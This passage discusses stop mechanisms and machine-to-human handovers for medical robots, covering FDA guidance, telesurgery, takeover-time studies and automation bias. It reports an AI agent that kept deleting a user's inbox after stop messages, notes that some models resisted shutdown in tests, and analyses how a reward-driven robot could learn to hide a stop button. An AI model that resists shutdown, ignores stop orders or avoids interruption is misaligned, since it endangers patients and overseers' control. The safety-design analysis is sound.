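It is less clear why her stop messages did not work. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice told the agent to stop, in different words each time. Some commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". If she didn't send that exact message, the software may have treated her orders as ordinary conversation.

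The messages may also have been waiting in a queue. *Steering queue*, in OpenClaw's documentation, states that in the default mode a new message does not interrupt a running tool. Depending on the settings, the agent receives the message after its current set of actions or after the whole task, although one setting aborts the task immediately. The documentation is undated and may describe a later version than Yue's. Her own account and screenshots are the main evidence for the incident, which the AI Incident Database (2026) has since listed.

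Either explanation would be serious for a machine that touches a patient. Suppose a talking assistant sends the robot three commands in one turn, to position the needle, insert it and attach a tube. Each command takes four seconds, and the patient says "stop" after the first second. If the assistant reads new messages only at the end of its turn, it learns of her objection 11 seconds later, when the needle is already in her arm. If it reads them only at the end of the task, it learns of her objection after the blood draw is over.

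A built-in stop word is faster, but only if people use it, and a frightened patient is more likely to say "no, no, take it out" than the exact command. Like any other command, "stop" can get lost or go to the wrong robot. The assistant may answer "Of course, I've stopped" when the command never reached the robot, since a language model can produce that sentence without any information from the machine.

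### A stop path that bypasses the assistant

The patient's stop signal should go directly to the robot's controller. A button can have its own wires to the controller. For speech, a small program that detects only stop words and cries of distress can send the signal while the language model is still processing what the patient said. The robot halts and moves to its safe state, and the assistant is notified afterwards so that it can explain what is happening. The robot itself should confirm that it has stopped, for example with a light on its arm.

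This separate path should be able to stop the robot but not start it. At worst, a fault in the path would then cause an unnecessary interruption, provided the robot ends up in the right safe state.

A stop command also has to work when the assistant has crashed. One method is a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if it no longer receives regular signals. The kidney robot works this way. Its arms stop when the supervisor ends the control program, because they no longer receive commands. Yue also had to end a program, but she had to get to her computer first, and any emails deleted in the meantime would have to be recovered.

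Designers should choose the safe state for a watchdog stop as carefully as for any other stop. A blood-drawing robot that loses contact with its controller during the needle step should take the needle out. But an insulin pump that loses contact with a phone should keep running in its fallback mode, because phones run out of battery every day.

Staff can easily test whether the stop path is independent. They can start a mock draw on a rubber arm, crash the assistant or disconnect the network, and press the button. They can also ask the assistant a long question and say "stop" in the middle of its answer. If the needle is still moving after the permitted time, the stop depends on something it should not.

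In tests, some language models have sometimes resisted being shut down, which is another reason to keep them out of the stop path.

### Would a calculating robot let someone switch it off?

Wiring is enough to stop a robot with a simple controller. AI safety researchers have asked what happens when someone tries to stop a system that chooses its actions by estimating their value, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving anything.

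*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model in which a robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for a person. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, letting her decide is never worse on average than acting alone, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

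Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and block the bad one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whichever kind of action it is. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the expected value of letting her decide is

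0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below about 0.43, so in this example the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong four times in ten.

The result depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is. If it assigns a probability of 0.98 to the action being good, acting alone is worth 9.2, and deferring to a person who is wrong with probability *e* is worth 9.8 − 10.4*e*. The robot should therefore defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 6% of the time. A robot that is confident for bad reasons would have little incentive to accept correction, even when it needs it.

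A system that learns from rewards may also learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its rewards, a problem Orseau and Armstrong (2016) examined in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Suppose a blood-drawing robot receives one point for every completed draw. Suppose also that 10% of patients use the stop button when the robot explains it, and only 4% do when it skips the explanation. The robot would average 0.90 points per attempt with the explanation and 0.96 without, so it could learn to leave the explanation out.

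Orseau and Armstrong propose designing the learning process so that interruptions do not affect what the system learns to prefer. They showed that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property under certain conditions. It values each step by the best action that could follow, even if someone prevents that action. In the example, both options would be worth one point, so the robot would gain nothing by hiding the button. A related method, Sarsa, uses what actually happened next, including interruptions, so it must be modified to have the same property.

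This protection discards information that a manufacturer might want. If patients keep stopping the robot because it inserts the needle at a painful angle, somebody should change the angle. People can review the stops and correct the design without penalizing the robot for each stop. A robot whose software stays fixed between approved updates also can't learn to avoid being stopped, although the next version could if the manufacturer trained it on records of completed draws.

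A patient's right to stop comes from the law on consent, not from either piece of research. In the off-switch game, the person's decision matters because it gives the robot evidence of the action's value. If she is wrong often enough, the robot does better to ignore her. In law, a patient with capacity may refuse a blood test that would certainly benefit her, for a poor reason or for none. Her "stop" withdraws permission even if stopping is not best for her.

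The calculation is more useful for a supervisor's stop, because a nurse interrupts the robot to protect the patient and can be right or wrong about the danger. Her error rate could help a clinic decide how much training she needs or which alarms to show her. The patient's stop should be kept outside the calculation, as a fixed condition on everything the robot does, so that the robot only has to work out how to stop without hurting the patient.

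## Passing control between machine and human

A machine that stops safely often leaves work for somebody else. If a blood-drawing robot takes the needle out when the tube is half full, a nurse has to decide whether to try again. If an insulin pump stops adjusting doses at 3 a.m., its wearer has to manage her own glucose until morning. A handover transfers control and responsibility between a machine and a person, or between two people. Control can pass at the press of a button, but the person who takes over cannot use it well until she knows how the patient is and what the machine has already done.

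### The steps of a handover

Suppose blood stops flowing into the second tube in the imaginary clinic, and the robot cannot restore the flow. The nurse has to take over from another room.

| Step | In the blood draw | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | Sensors register no flow for five seconds | The robot keeps trying |
| Alert | A tone sounds and chair 2 lights up on the nurse's screen | The alert looks like a dozen minor ones |
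| Keep the patient safe | The robot loosens the tourniquet, holds the needle still, and withdraws it if nobody arrives within a minute | The robot waits indefinitely with the needle in |
| Inform | The screen shows what the robot has done and what remains | The nurse arrives without knowing whether the needle is in |
| Transfer | The nurse presses "take over" at the chair, and the robot stops accepting other commands | Two parties have control, or neither does |
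| Confirm | The nurse repeats the patient's state aloud, and a light on the robot shows "manual" | She thinks the robot is still pressing on the puncture |
| Log | The system records each step and its time | Nobody can work out later who had control |

The steps overlap, because the robot must protect the patient from the moment it detects the problem, whether or not anyone has seen the alert. Detection is seldom certain. Eide and Holt argue in their draft that a trigger with many false alarms should lead only to a response that causes little disruption. A brief dip in the flow could therefore prompt the nurse to glance at her screen, while a full handover would happen only once the flow had stopped.

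As with the kidney robot, a person can help only if there is enough time, and a handover adds the time she needs to understand the situation:

time before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Acting includes getting to the patient and waiting for the action to take effect. Suppose the nurse needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to read it, 25 to walk to the chair and 10 to deal with the needle, a total of 45 seconds. A tube that fills too slowly does no harm for several minutes, so she has time to deal with it. A patient who has fainted may slide off the chair within a few seconds, so the robot has to take the needle out without waiting for her.

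Designers can go through the foreseeable events one by one and work out which leave enough time for a person to take over. When there isn't enough time, the machine must reach a safe state unaided, and the person takes over from there.

### What the FDA recommends for closed-loop devices

The FDA gives detailed advice on handovers in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, such as automatic ventilators, anaesthesia machines and insulin systems. A blood-drawing robot is not a closed-loop device in this sense, but most of the reasoning still applies.

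Entrance criteria are the information a device needs about the patient, itself and its surroundings before an automated mode begins. For example, a ventilator might require a steady signal from the patient's finger sensor and a target that a clinician has entered before it starts adjusting oxygen automatically.

The FDA guidance's list of definitions describes exit criteria as the information that the device gives the user as a mode is ending, including the patient's state, the device's state and the treatment delivered. An engineer would probably take the term to mean the conditions under which the mode ends, and elsewhere the guidance seems to use it in that sense as well. A manufacturer needs both the conditions and the information, since a rule for ending automation is of little use to a nurse who doesn't know that it has just taken effect.

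A device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and can no longer work as intended. The FDA recommends that this mode not impede a user who wants to take over. If the mode depends on a response from the user, the manufacturer should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the necessary controls. For example, a nurse cannot really take over if she needs a technician's passcode to change the infusion rate.

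Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode a device is in. A closed-loop anaesthesia machine may use one algorithm to put the patient to sleep, another to keep her asleep and a third to let her wake up. If the anaesthetist thinks the machine is still adjusting the dose when it has changed to a fixed rate, neither of them is adjusting the dose. The FDA recommends that the device show its current mode and announce and explain every change of mode.

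A closed-loop device can also hide the patient's decline. Suppose a pump keeps a patient's blood pressure at 70 by raising her drug rate from 4 to 16 millilitres an hour over an afternoon. Because the pressure doesn't fall, the low-pressure alarm doesn't sound. If the sensor then fails, the nurse takes over a patient who is much sicker than the pressure readings suggest. For this reason, the FDA recommends showing how much treatment the device is giving and has given, and warning the user when it approaches its limits. The nurse could then see the drug rate climbing before having to take over.

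Manufacturers should also test whether people can do what the design requires of them. If a fallback mode requires the user to respond, the FDA recommends checking that users can do so and carry out the expected tasks. If the instructions rely on the user to spot a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. Test participants should get the same training as real users. Simulation may not be enough, because some mistakes appear only when people use the automation with real patients.

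This is a demanding standard if manufacturers take it seriously. A newly trained volunteer who expects a fault will probably respond well, so a better test would have her watch an uneventful display for two hours before the sensor fails. The FDA also suggests that trainees practise with failed automation and missing alerts, partly to counter automation bias and skill loss.

The guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning. The FDA advises manufacturers to discuss machine-learning algorithms with the agency, and asks them to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the training data represent the intended patients. This leaves a gap for handovers, because a disconnected sensor is easy to detect, but a learned algorithm can produce an ordinary-looking dose for a patient unlike any in its training data without a fault that would trigger the fallback mode.

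### A sensor comes off during anaesthesia

In the guidance's example, a sensor becomes disconnected while a device is delivering a drug automatically. The device notifies the user and continues at a preset rate. It also shows how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the patient's recent vital signs, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a pump keeps a patient asleep by adjusting her anaesthetic according to her brain activity. At 10:00 an electrode comes off her forehead. The pump has been running at 52 millilitres an hour for the past ten minutes, and it now changes to its preset rate of 40. The screen could read: "Brain sensor disconnected at 10:00. Fixed rate 40 mL/h. Previous rate 52 mL/h. Total given 65 mL. Blood pressure and heart rate steady for 15 minutes. Check the forehead electrode."

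The previous rate is the most urgent number on that screen because the patient is now getting 23% less of the drug than she was a minute ago and may begin to wake. A preset rate is a reasonable guess for a typical patient, but this patient may need more or less. The anaesthetist sees the patient move, gives 3 millilitres by hand and reattaches the electrode. At 10:06 the anaesthetist wants to return to automatic control.

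Before automation resumes, the pump prompts the anaesthetist to enter what she gave by hand. Suppose the patient may receive at most 15 millilitres in any 15 minutes. The pump has delivered about 12 in the past 15 minutes (nine minutes at the old rate and six at the preset one). Its record would allow another 3 millilitres, but the anaesthetist has already given 3 by hand. If she doesn't enter her dose, the patient could receive 18 millilitres, 20% over the limit.

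### An insulin pump returns to manual mode

Automated insulin systems hand control to someone who may be asleep. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, an older review, notes that sensor failures can end closed-loop operation. It also describes sensor errors from incorrect calibration, rapid changes in glucose and very low readings. The last two mean that sensors tend to be least accurate when the wearer most needs the right dose.

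How often a system leaves automatic mode matters as much to its wearer as how well it controls her glucose. Since the FDA recommends that devices log every change of mode, manufacturers should be able to publish the number of exits per week, their causes, how many happen at night, and how long people take to restore automatic mode. An average alone could mislead, because an exit at breakfast is a nuisance but one at 3 a.m. may leave the wearer without automatic protection until she wakes.

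The danger also depends on which way her glucose is moving. If it is high, she usually has hours to respond. But suppose the sensor fails when her glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, and the pump has already stopped giving insulin because of the fall. At that rate, she will reach 54, a seriously low level, in 36 minutes. If she needs 10 minutes to wake to the alarm, 3 to understand it, 2 to eat some sugar and 15 for the sugar to work, the total is 30 minutes, which leaves 6 to spare. If she takes 20 minutes to wake, the total is 40 and the handover comes too late.

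The fallback mode can make this worse by returning the pump to its usual background rate, which restarts insulin that the algorithm had stopped for good reason. It would be safer to keep the insulin off for a short, fixed period if the last reliable trend showed glucose falling. The pump cannot give her sugar, so the alarm should also go to somebody else if she does not respond.

### When the link to a remote surgeon fails

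In remote surgery, the surgeon may be in another city while a local team stays with the patient. If the connection fails or becomes too slow, the local team has to take over.

Delay causes trouble well before the link fails. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* describes measurements of brain activity in people operating a robot. Above a delay of about 150 milliseconds, the operators noticed that their right hand had become harder to control and changed how they worked. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many made a small movement and waited to see its result before making the next, which is sensible when threading a needle but works poorly when an artery is bleeding.

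*Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a programme in São Paulo where surgeons set the limit for network delay at 200 milliseconds, in line with Brazilian recommendations. The protocol passes control to the local team if the delay exceeds that limit, if a technical or surgical problem arises, or if the local console develops a fault. Experienced chest surgeons stand ready at the bedside. None of these conditions arose in the programme's first two operations, so the local team did not have to take over.

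Most recent links have stayed within such limits. In a randomised trial of urological operations, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, the average round-trip delay ranged from 20 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometres to 48 milliseconds over 2,800. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average of 164 milliseconds and a peak of 197 for operations between Asia and the Middle East. The team saw no effect on any step, and the local surgeon never had to take over. However, the average exceeded the delay at which operators in the brain study noticed a change, and the peak was only just below the Brazilian limit.

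The takeover itself has had much less testing. In an early Chinese trial with 18 patients, *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, a local surgeon could take control immediately from a second console if something went wrong. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports an actual takeover. In the first of five operations, a faulty local cable interrupted the commands, and the bedside surgeon completed about the last ten minutes without harm to the patient. In the fourth, the power failed briefly at the patient's hospital, but a backup supply kept the robot and the network running.

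A successful takeover near the end of an operation is weak evidence that one would succeed in the middle of a difficult step. The time the local surgeon needs to understand the situation is the hardest part of a takeover to predict. She may need only a few seconds if she is at the second console following every move, but if she is helping with another task, she has to find out which vessel the remote surgeon was about to cut. The robot should hold its instruments still until she is ready.

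If the delay on an unstable link moves between 190 and 210 milliseconds every few seconds, a simple threshold would pass control back and forth between the remote and local surgeons. Once the local surgeon has taken over, she should keep control until both surgeons agree to return it, even if the link recovers at once.

### Getting a robot away from the patient

Sometimes the team has to remove a surgical robot altogether. Its arms are attached to tubes in the patient's body and get in the way of anyone who needs to press on her chest or open her abdomen. Removing the arms is called undocking. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) puts the rate of conversion to another method at about 1% of robotic operations.

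In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) timed six teams in Dresden as they handled a simulated cardiac arrest. The simulations took place in real operating rooms, with a manikin under surgical drapes and the lights off, as in a normal operation. Three teams had a da Vinci and three had a Hugo, Medtronic's competing robot. Each team did the simulation twice on one day, with a debriefing and a flowchart in between. A third, unannounced simulation followed three to five months later.

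The average time from the start of the emergency to the first chest compressions fell from 58.2 seconds to 46.8 and then to 31.8. The time it took to undock the robot did not fall (29.7, 30.0 and 33.0 seconds). Instead, the teams started undocking sooner, after 7.2 seconds in the last round compared with 18.5 in the first, and apparently took less time between removing the robot and starting compressions. The share of teams that announced the emergency also rose, from a third in the first round to five of six in the last.

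Hübler and colleagues compare their results with two earlier simulation studies, by teams under Patki and Huser:

| Study | Time to chest compressions, before and after training | Time to undock, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues | 58 s, then 32 s | 30 s, then 33 s |
| Patki | 101 s, then 48 s | 86 s, then 25 s |
| Huser | 71 s, then 25 s | About 110 s, then 40 s |

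Timing may not have started at the same point in each study, so the table is more useful for seeing changes within each row than for comparing hospitals. Teams that were slow at undocking improved greatly, while the experienced Dresden staff had little room to improve.

Undocking the robot faster did not lead to earlier chest compressions. In simulations, staff undocked the da Vinci in 20.8 seconds on average and the Hugo in 41.0, but compressions started after 48.0 seconds with the da Vinci and 43.2 with the Hugo, a difference that could be due to chance. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, someone began compressions when all the instruments were out but one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless advise teams to wait until the robot is fully clear, because that is easier to see than whether an instrument remains inside the patient.

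These times come from a small study in which staff knew how to use the robots and no patient was at risk. In the same group's earlier work on real patients, ordinary undocking took 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 with the Hugo. People can clearly work much faster in an emergency, but they may need to be more careful with a patient than with a manikin.

Severe bleeding calls for a different order of steps because one of the robot's arms may be clamping the damaged vessel, as in Clanahan and Awad's protocol. Ryan and colleagues asked 52 experts from ten countries, mostly surgeons and their assistants, to vote on what a team should do. All agreed that the surgeon should declare the emergency aloud. Nearly all agreed that she should say which arms must come off and that the team should acknowledge it. Every expert who voted on the statement about controlled removal agreed that the arm holding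 the vessel should stay until another instrument or a hand has control of the bleeding.

Agreement was lowest, at 83%, on whether the surgeon at the console should stop operating as soon as she decides to undock, even if she has not controlled the bleeding. The doubt is understandable, since she may be best placed to control the bleeding at that moment. The experts voted on each statement separately, but Ryan and colleagues arranged the statements into a sequence themselves and did not put that order to a vote. This is a weakness, because mistakes in the order can be dangerous.

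The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* supports that concern. It describes 20 simulations in which teams converted a robotic prostate operation to open surgery. Practice, clearer roles and a rearranged room cut the conversion time by 55%, and 70% of the errors involved the lack of a set sequence of tasks. Slower teams also made more errors, though poor organisation may explain both.

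The machine can also delay the team. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, nobody can drive the robot's cart away while any arm is attached to its tube. Staff may need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws by hand, and a manual lever to move the cart if the power has failed. Teams are most likely to need a handover plan in an emergency when the robot isn't working. A plan that assumes a working robot would then fail, so teams should practise with the power off.

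### How quickly people take over

Researchers have studied takeovers far more often in cars than in hospitals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control from an automated car. Across 520 averages from different experimental conditions, drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a visible hazard.

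Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers braked in less than a second when they saw a red stop sign, but took almost 20 seconds to take over when a countdown gave them a full minute. The slower drivers were not necessarily less able, since people with more time tend to use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, which may make the takeover safer.

Comparisons within the same studies show more clearly what slows people down. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a warning they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, although this result came from few studies. Age had no clear effect.

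The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much time to allow. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents come from unusually slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot show how much time is safe. Some studies also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages look better. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers. Five seconds would be enough for the average driver in the meta-analysis but far too short for some of these drivers.

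Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the driver takes over. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into the next lane still has a fast takeover time. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, notes that times in real cars can differ substantially.

The comparison with medicine is also limited because a driver is already in her seat with the controls in front of her, while a nurse may have to cross a corridor. Unlike most drivers, a nurse who has watched robots for a year may also be out of practice at the manual task, such as using a needle. The times in seconds therefore do not transfer to a clinic. The direction of the effects probably does, which suggests using a sound or vibration as well as a screen, keeping supervisors free of other hand-held tasks, and rehearsing. The improvement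 in the Dresden simulations is consistent with this.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that moves the camera by itself during keyhole surgery. A surgeon with 27 years of experience completed an operation in 16.2 minutes without taking over the camera, while a surgeon with five years of experience needed 35.4 minutes and took over four times. Each surgeon did only one operation, so the difference may have other causes. But if experience explains it, the least experienced surgeons will have to take over most often, and a hospital that tests a robot only with its most experienced surgeons will underestimate the number of handovers.

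*Real-time digital assistance improves surgeon efficiency and autonomy in robotic microvascular anastomosis*, a pilot study of a robot for joining tiny blood vessels, uses a measure that other researchers should copy. The robot disconnects the surgeon's controls when she exceeds a safety or movement limit. The team counted these interruptions, timed how long she took to regain control, and compared her explanation of each one with the reason the robot had recorded. A mismatch is direct evidence of mode confusion, which recovery time alone can miss because a surgeon could reconnect within two seconds without knowing what had gone wrong.

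### Handovers between clinicians

Hospitals have long experience of handing over patients at shift changes. The best-known method is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, a form of read-back, the person taking over sums up what she has heard.

The I-PASS study (2014) introduced this method, along with training for junior doctors, at children's hospitals in North America. Medical errors fell afterwards. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, and nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the mnemonic and how much from the training. The study is still the best reason to think that the quality of a handover affects patients.

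Two studies of anaesthesia tested whether handovers are harmful in themselves, with different results. In a cohort study, Jones and colleagues (2018) examined the records of patients who had major surgery in Ontario. Those whose anaesthetist handed over completely to another during the operation were more likely to die, return to hospital or suffer a major complication within 30 days. The randomised HandiCAP trial (2022) assigned patients in German hospitals either to have such a handover or to keep the same anaesthetist, and found no significant difference in a similar combination of outcomes.

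The most likely explanation is that handovers happen more often in operations that were already risky. Take 1,000 long operations with a complication rate of 40% and 1,000 short ones with a rate of 20%, and suppose that handovers have no effect at all. If 100 of the long operations and 10 of the short ones include a handover, then

complications with a handover = (40 + 2) / 110 = 38%

complications without = (360 + 198) / 1,890 = 30%

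In this invented example, handovers appear to add eight or nine percentage points of risk although they have no effect on it. Jones and colleagues adjusted their results for differences they could measure, which removes much of this problem, but medical records may not show that an operation was going badly when the shift ended. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, including unrecorded ones.

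The trial is therefore stronger evidence on whether a handover causes harm, but it does not show that every handover is safe. Staff in a trial know that the handover is coming and that researchers will study the result, while in ordinary practice a tired anaesthetist may leave in the middle of a crisis. A trial can also miss a small effect. The three studies suggest that passing a patient to a colleague is not dangerous in itself but can be if done carelessly. Neither anaesthesia study tested a handover from a machine, which staff cannot question a few minutes later about something it left out.

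### A handover message for the blood draw

The structure of I-PASS works for a machine too, provided the most urgent facts come first and the message is short enough to read on the way to the chair. Suppose that at 10:04 a patient says she feels faint while the second tube is filling. The robot takes the needle out, presses gauze on the puncture and alerts the nurse:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
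| How urgent it is | "Chair 2. Come now. Patient awake but feels faint." |
| Current state | "Needle out at 10:04. Robot pressing gauze on left inner elbow. Tourniquet loose." |
| What has happened | "One puncture. Tube 1 full, tube 2 half full, tube 3 not started." |
| What to do | "Recline the chair and check the patient. Take over the gauze before you release her arm." |
| What may happen next | "If she stops answering, the robot will keep pressing and call the emergency team." |
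| What to confirm | "Say the chair number, where the needle is, and who is pressing on the puncture." |

As with announcements to the patient, the robot should take every fact in this message from its sensors and log. If it cannot tell whether the needle is out, it has to report that in the message, because the nurse will handle the arm differently.

At the chair, the nurse says, "Chair 2, needle out, robot still pressing." She puts her own hand on the gauze and presses "take over". The robot releases the pressure and moves away only after she has done both, and its light changes to "manual". The assistant tells the patient that the nurse is now looking after her. The log records when the alert sounded, when the nurse arrived and when she took control, so the clinic can check whether her 45 seconds were realistic.

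If the patient recovers and wants to finish, the nurse can draw the remaining blood herself or return control to the robot. Returning control requires the same checks as any other restart, and the nurse must also enter anything she did by hand. If she has filled a tube and doesn't enter it, the robot may fill it again.

If the nurse hasn't confirmed within 20 seconds, the alert goes to a second person, and the robot keeps pressing on the gauze.

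## Whether the supervisor catches errors, and who answers for harm

A handover starts only if the machine detects a problem. If a blood-drawing robot mistakes an artery for a vein, its software may not detect the error, and the nurse in the other room then gets no alert. Hospitals and regulators rely on a human supervisor to catch errors like this. Experiments suggest that even well-trained people who are trying hard often miss them.

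### How much harm a supervisor prevents

A supervisor prevents harm only if she notices an error and then acts in time:

harm remaining = error rate × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of acting in time)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot makes one harmful error in every 100 procedures. The supervisor notices 70% of these errors and acts in time on 60% of those she notices. She therefore prevents 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the harm, leaving 0.58 harmful errors per 100 procedures. More than half the harm still occurs, even though she notices most of the errors and acts in time on most of those she notices.

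A safer machine can leave patients slightly worse off. Suppose an upgrade cuts errors from 1 to 0.7 per 100, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, notices only 20% of them. The remaining harm is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.62 per 100. If the upgrade cut errors to 0.5 per 100 instead, the remaining harm would be 0.44, and patients would be better off even with the less attentive supervisor. A hospital therefore has to assess the machine and its supervisor together.

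The model leaves out any harm the supervisor causes by stepping in when the machine was right. It also uses the same chance of noticing for every error, although a nurse is much more likely to notice a patient fainting than a needle going too deep. A clinic would need a separate figure for the chance of noticing each serious kind of error.

### Why a willing supervisor misses things

Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. For example, a nurse supervising an automated blood draw reads "vein found" on the screen and accepts it, although the ultrasound image beside the words shows a vessel pulsing like an artery. A complacent nurse doesn't look at the screen at all, because she has watched 2,000 uneventful draws and has begun to use the time for paperwork. Training had encouraged the same complacency in one operator of the Therac-25, a radiation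 therapy machine.

Complacency and automation bias both make a supervisor less likely to notice errors, but they need different remedies. A complacent supervisor needs a reason to look at the screen, while one with automation bias is already looking and needs evidence that is independent of the machine's conclusion.

Loss of situational awareness means the supervisor no longer knows what is happening, what led to it and what is likely to come next. After a minute on the phone, a nurse sees a needle in the patient's arm at chair 2 but doesn't know whether this is the first attempt or the second. She may notice a problem late and then lose more time working out what it is, so both chances in the model fall.

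Skill loss mainly lowers the chance of acting in time. At the rates in the Dutch trial of the Aletta, three robots that saw 120 patients a day would pass over or miss about 14. A nurse who once drew blood from dozens of people a day, most of them easy, would get less practice, with only about 14 draws a day, nearly all on veins a robot could not manage.

Hashimoto and colleagues also describe confirmation bias, which can make a supervisor reject a machine's correct output. A surgeon who has already decided which structure is which may dismiss a correct warning and cut the bile duct, an error that more scepticism about machines would not prevent.

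### Doctors who followed wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. About 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while for the other group the researchers planted clinically significant errors in some of the suggestions.

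The newsletter AI-Rx reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that the doctors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the error-free advice. It gives the drop as 14 percentage points, which is presumably a statistically adjusted figure because the two averages differ by only 11.6. Accuracy for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower with the flawed advice.

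The averages may understate how badly the flawed advice misled doctors, because they include three cases in which the advice had no errors. If the whole loss came from the other three, accuracy on those fell by about 23 points. But the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct AI advice, which probably raised its scores, so some of the gap may come from help that the other doctors lacked. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk about the research, wrongly calls the comparison group "unassisted".

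GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But doctors who rarely see mistakes may be less likely to catch one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert followed the AI and moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The rate of such errors must be higher among assessments with wrong advice, since correct advice could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not change the rate but seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

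Experience only partly protects against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a study in which people reading mammograms rated about 80% correctly when the AI was right, but only 20% to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They also felt more confident with the software on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right, and confident clinicians have little reason to check again.

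Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which the researchers tried to use doctors' clinical notes to identify which consultations had involved the chatbot. They did little better than chance, which they call compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could accept an occasional wrong suggestion without visibly changing her notes overall, and comparing notes does not count the errors doctors missed.

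All these studies concern advice that people read at their own pace, so they apply most directly to a supervisor who approves something on a screen, such as a surgical plan or a proposed puncture site. A nurse watching a needle move has less time either to be persuaded or to have doubts.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

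The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

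Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. That is plausible, but the clinics also got much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second (including those with AI), mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

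The study also raises doubt about earlier trials in which AI appeared to help doctors find more adenomas. The Polish doctors' detection rate was 25.3% with the software on and 22.4% with it off, but 25.3% was no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they started using it. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on the others, a trial that compares the two will exaggerate the benefit.

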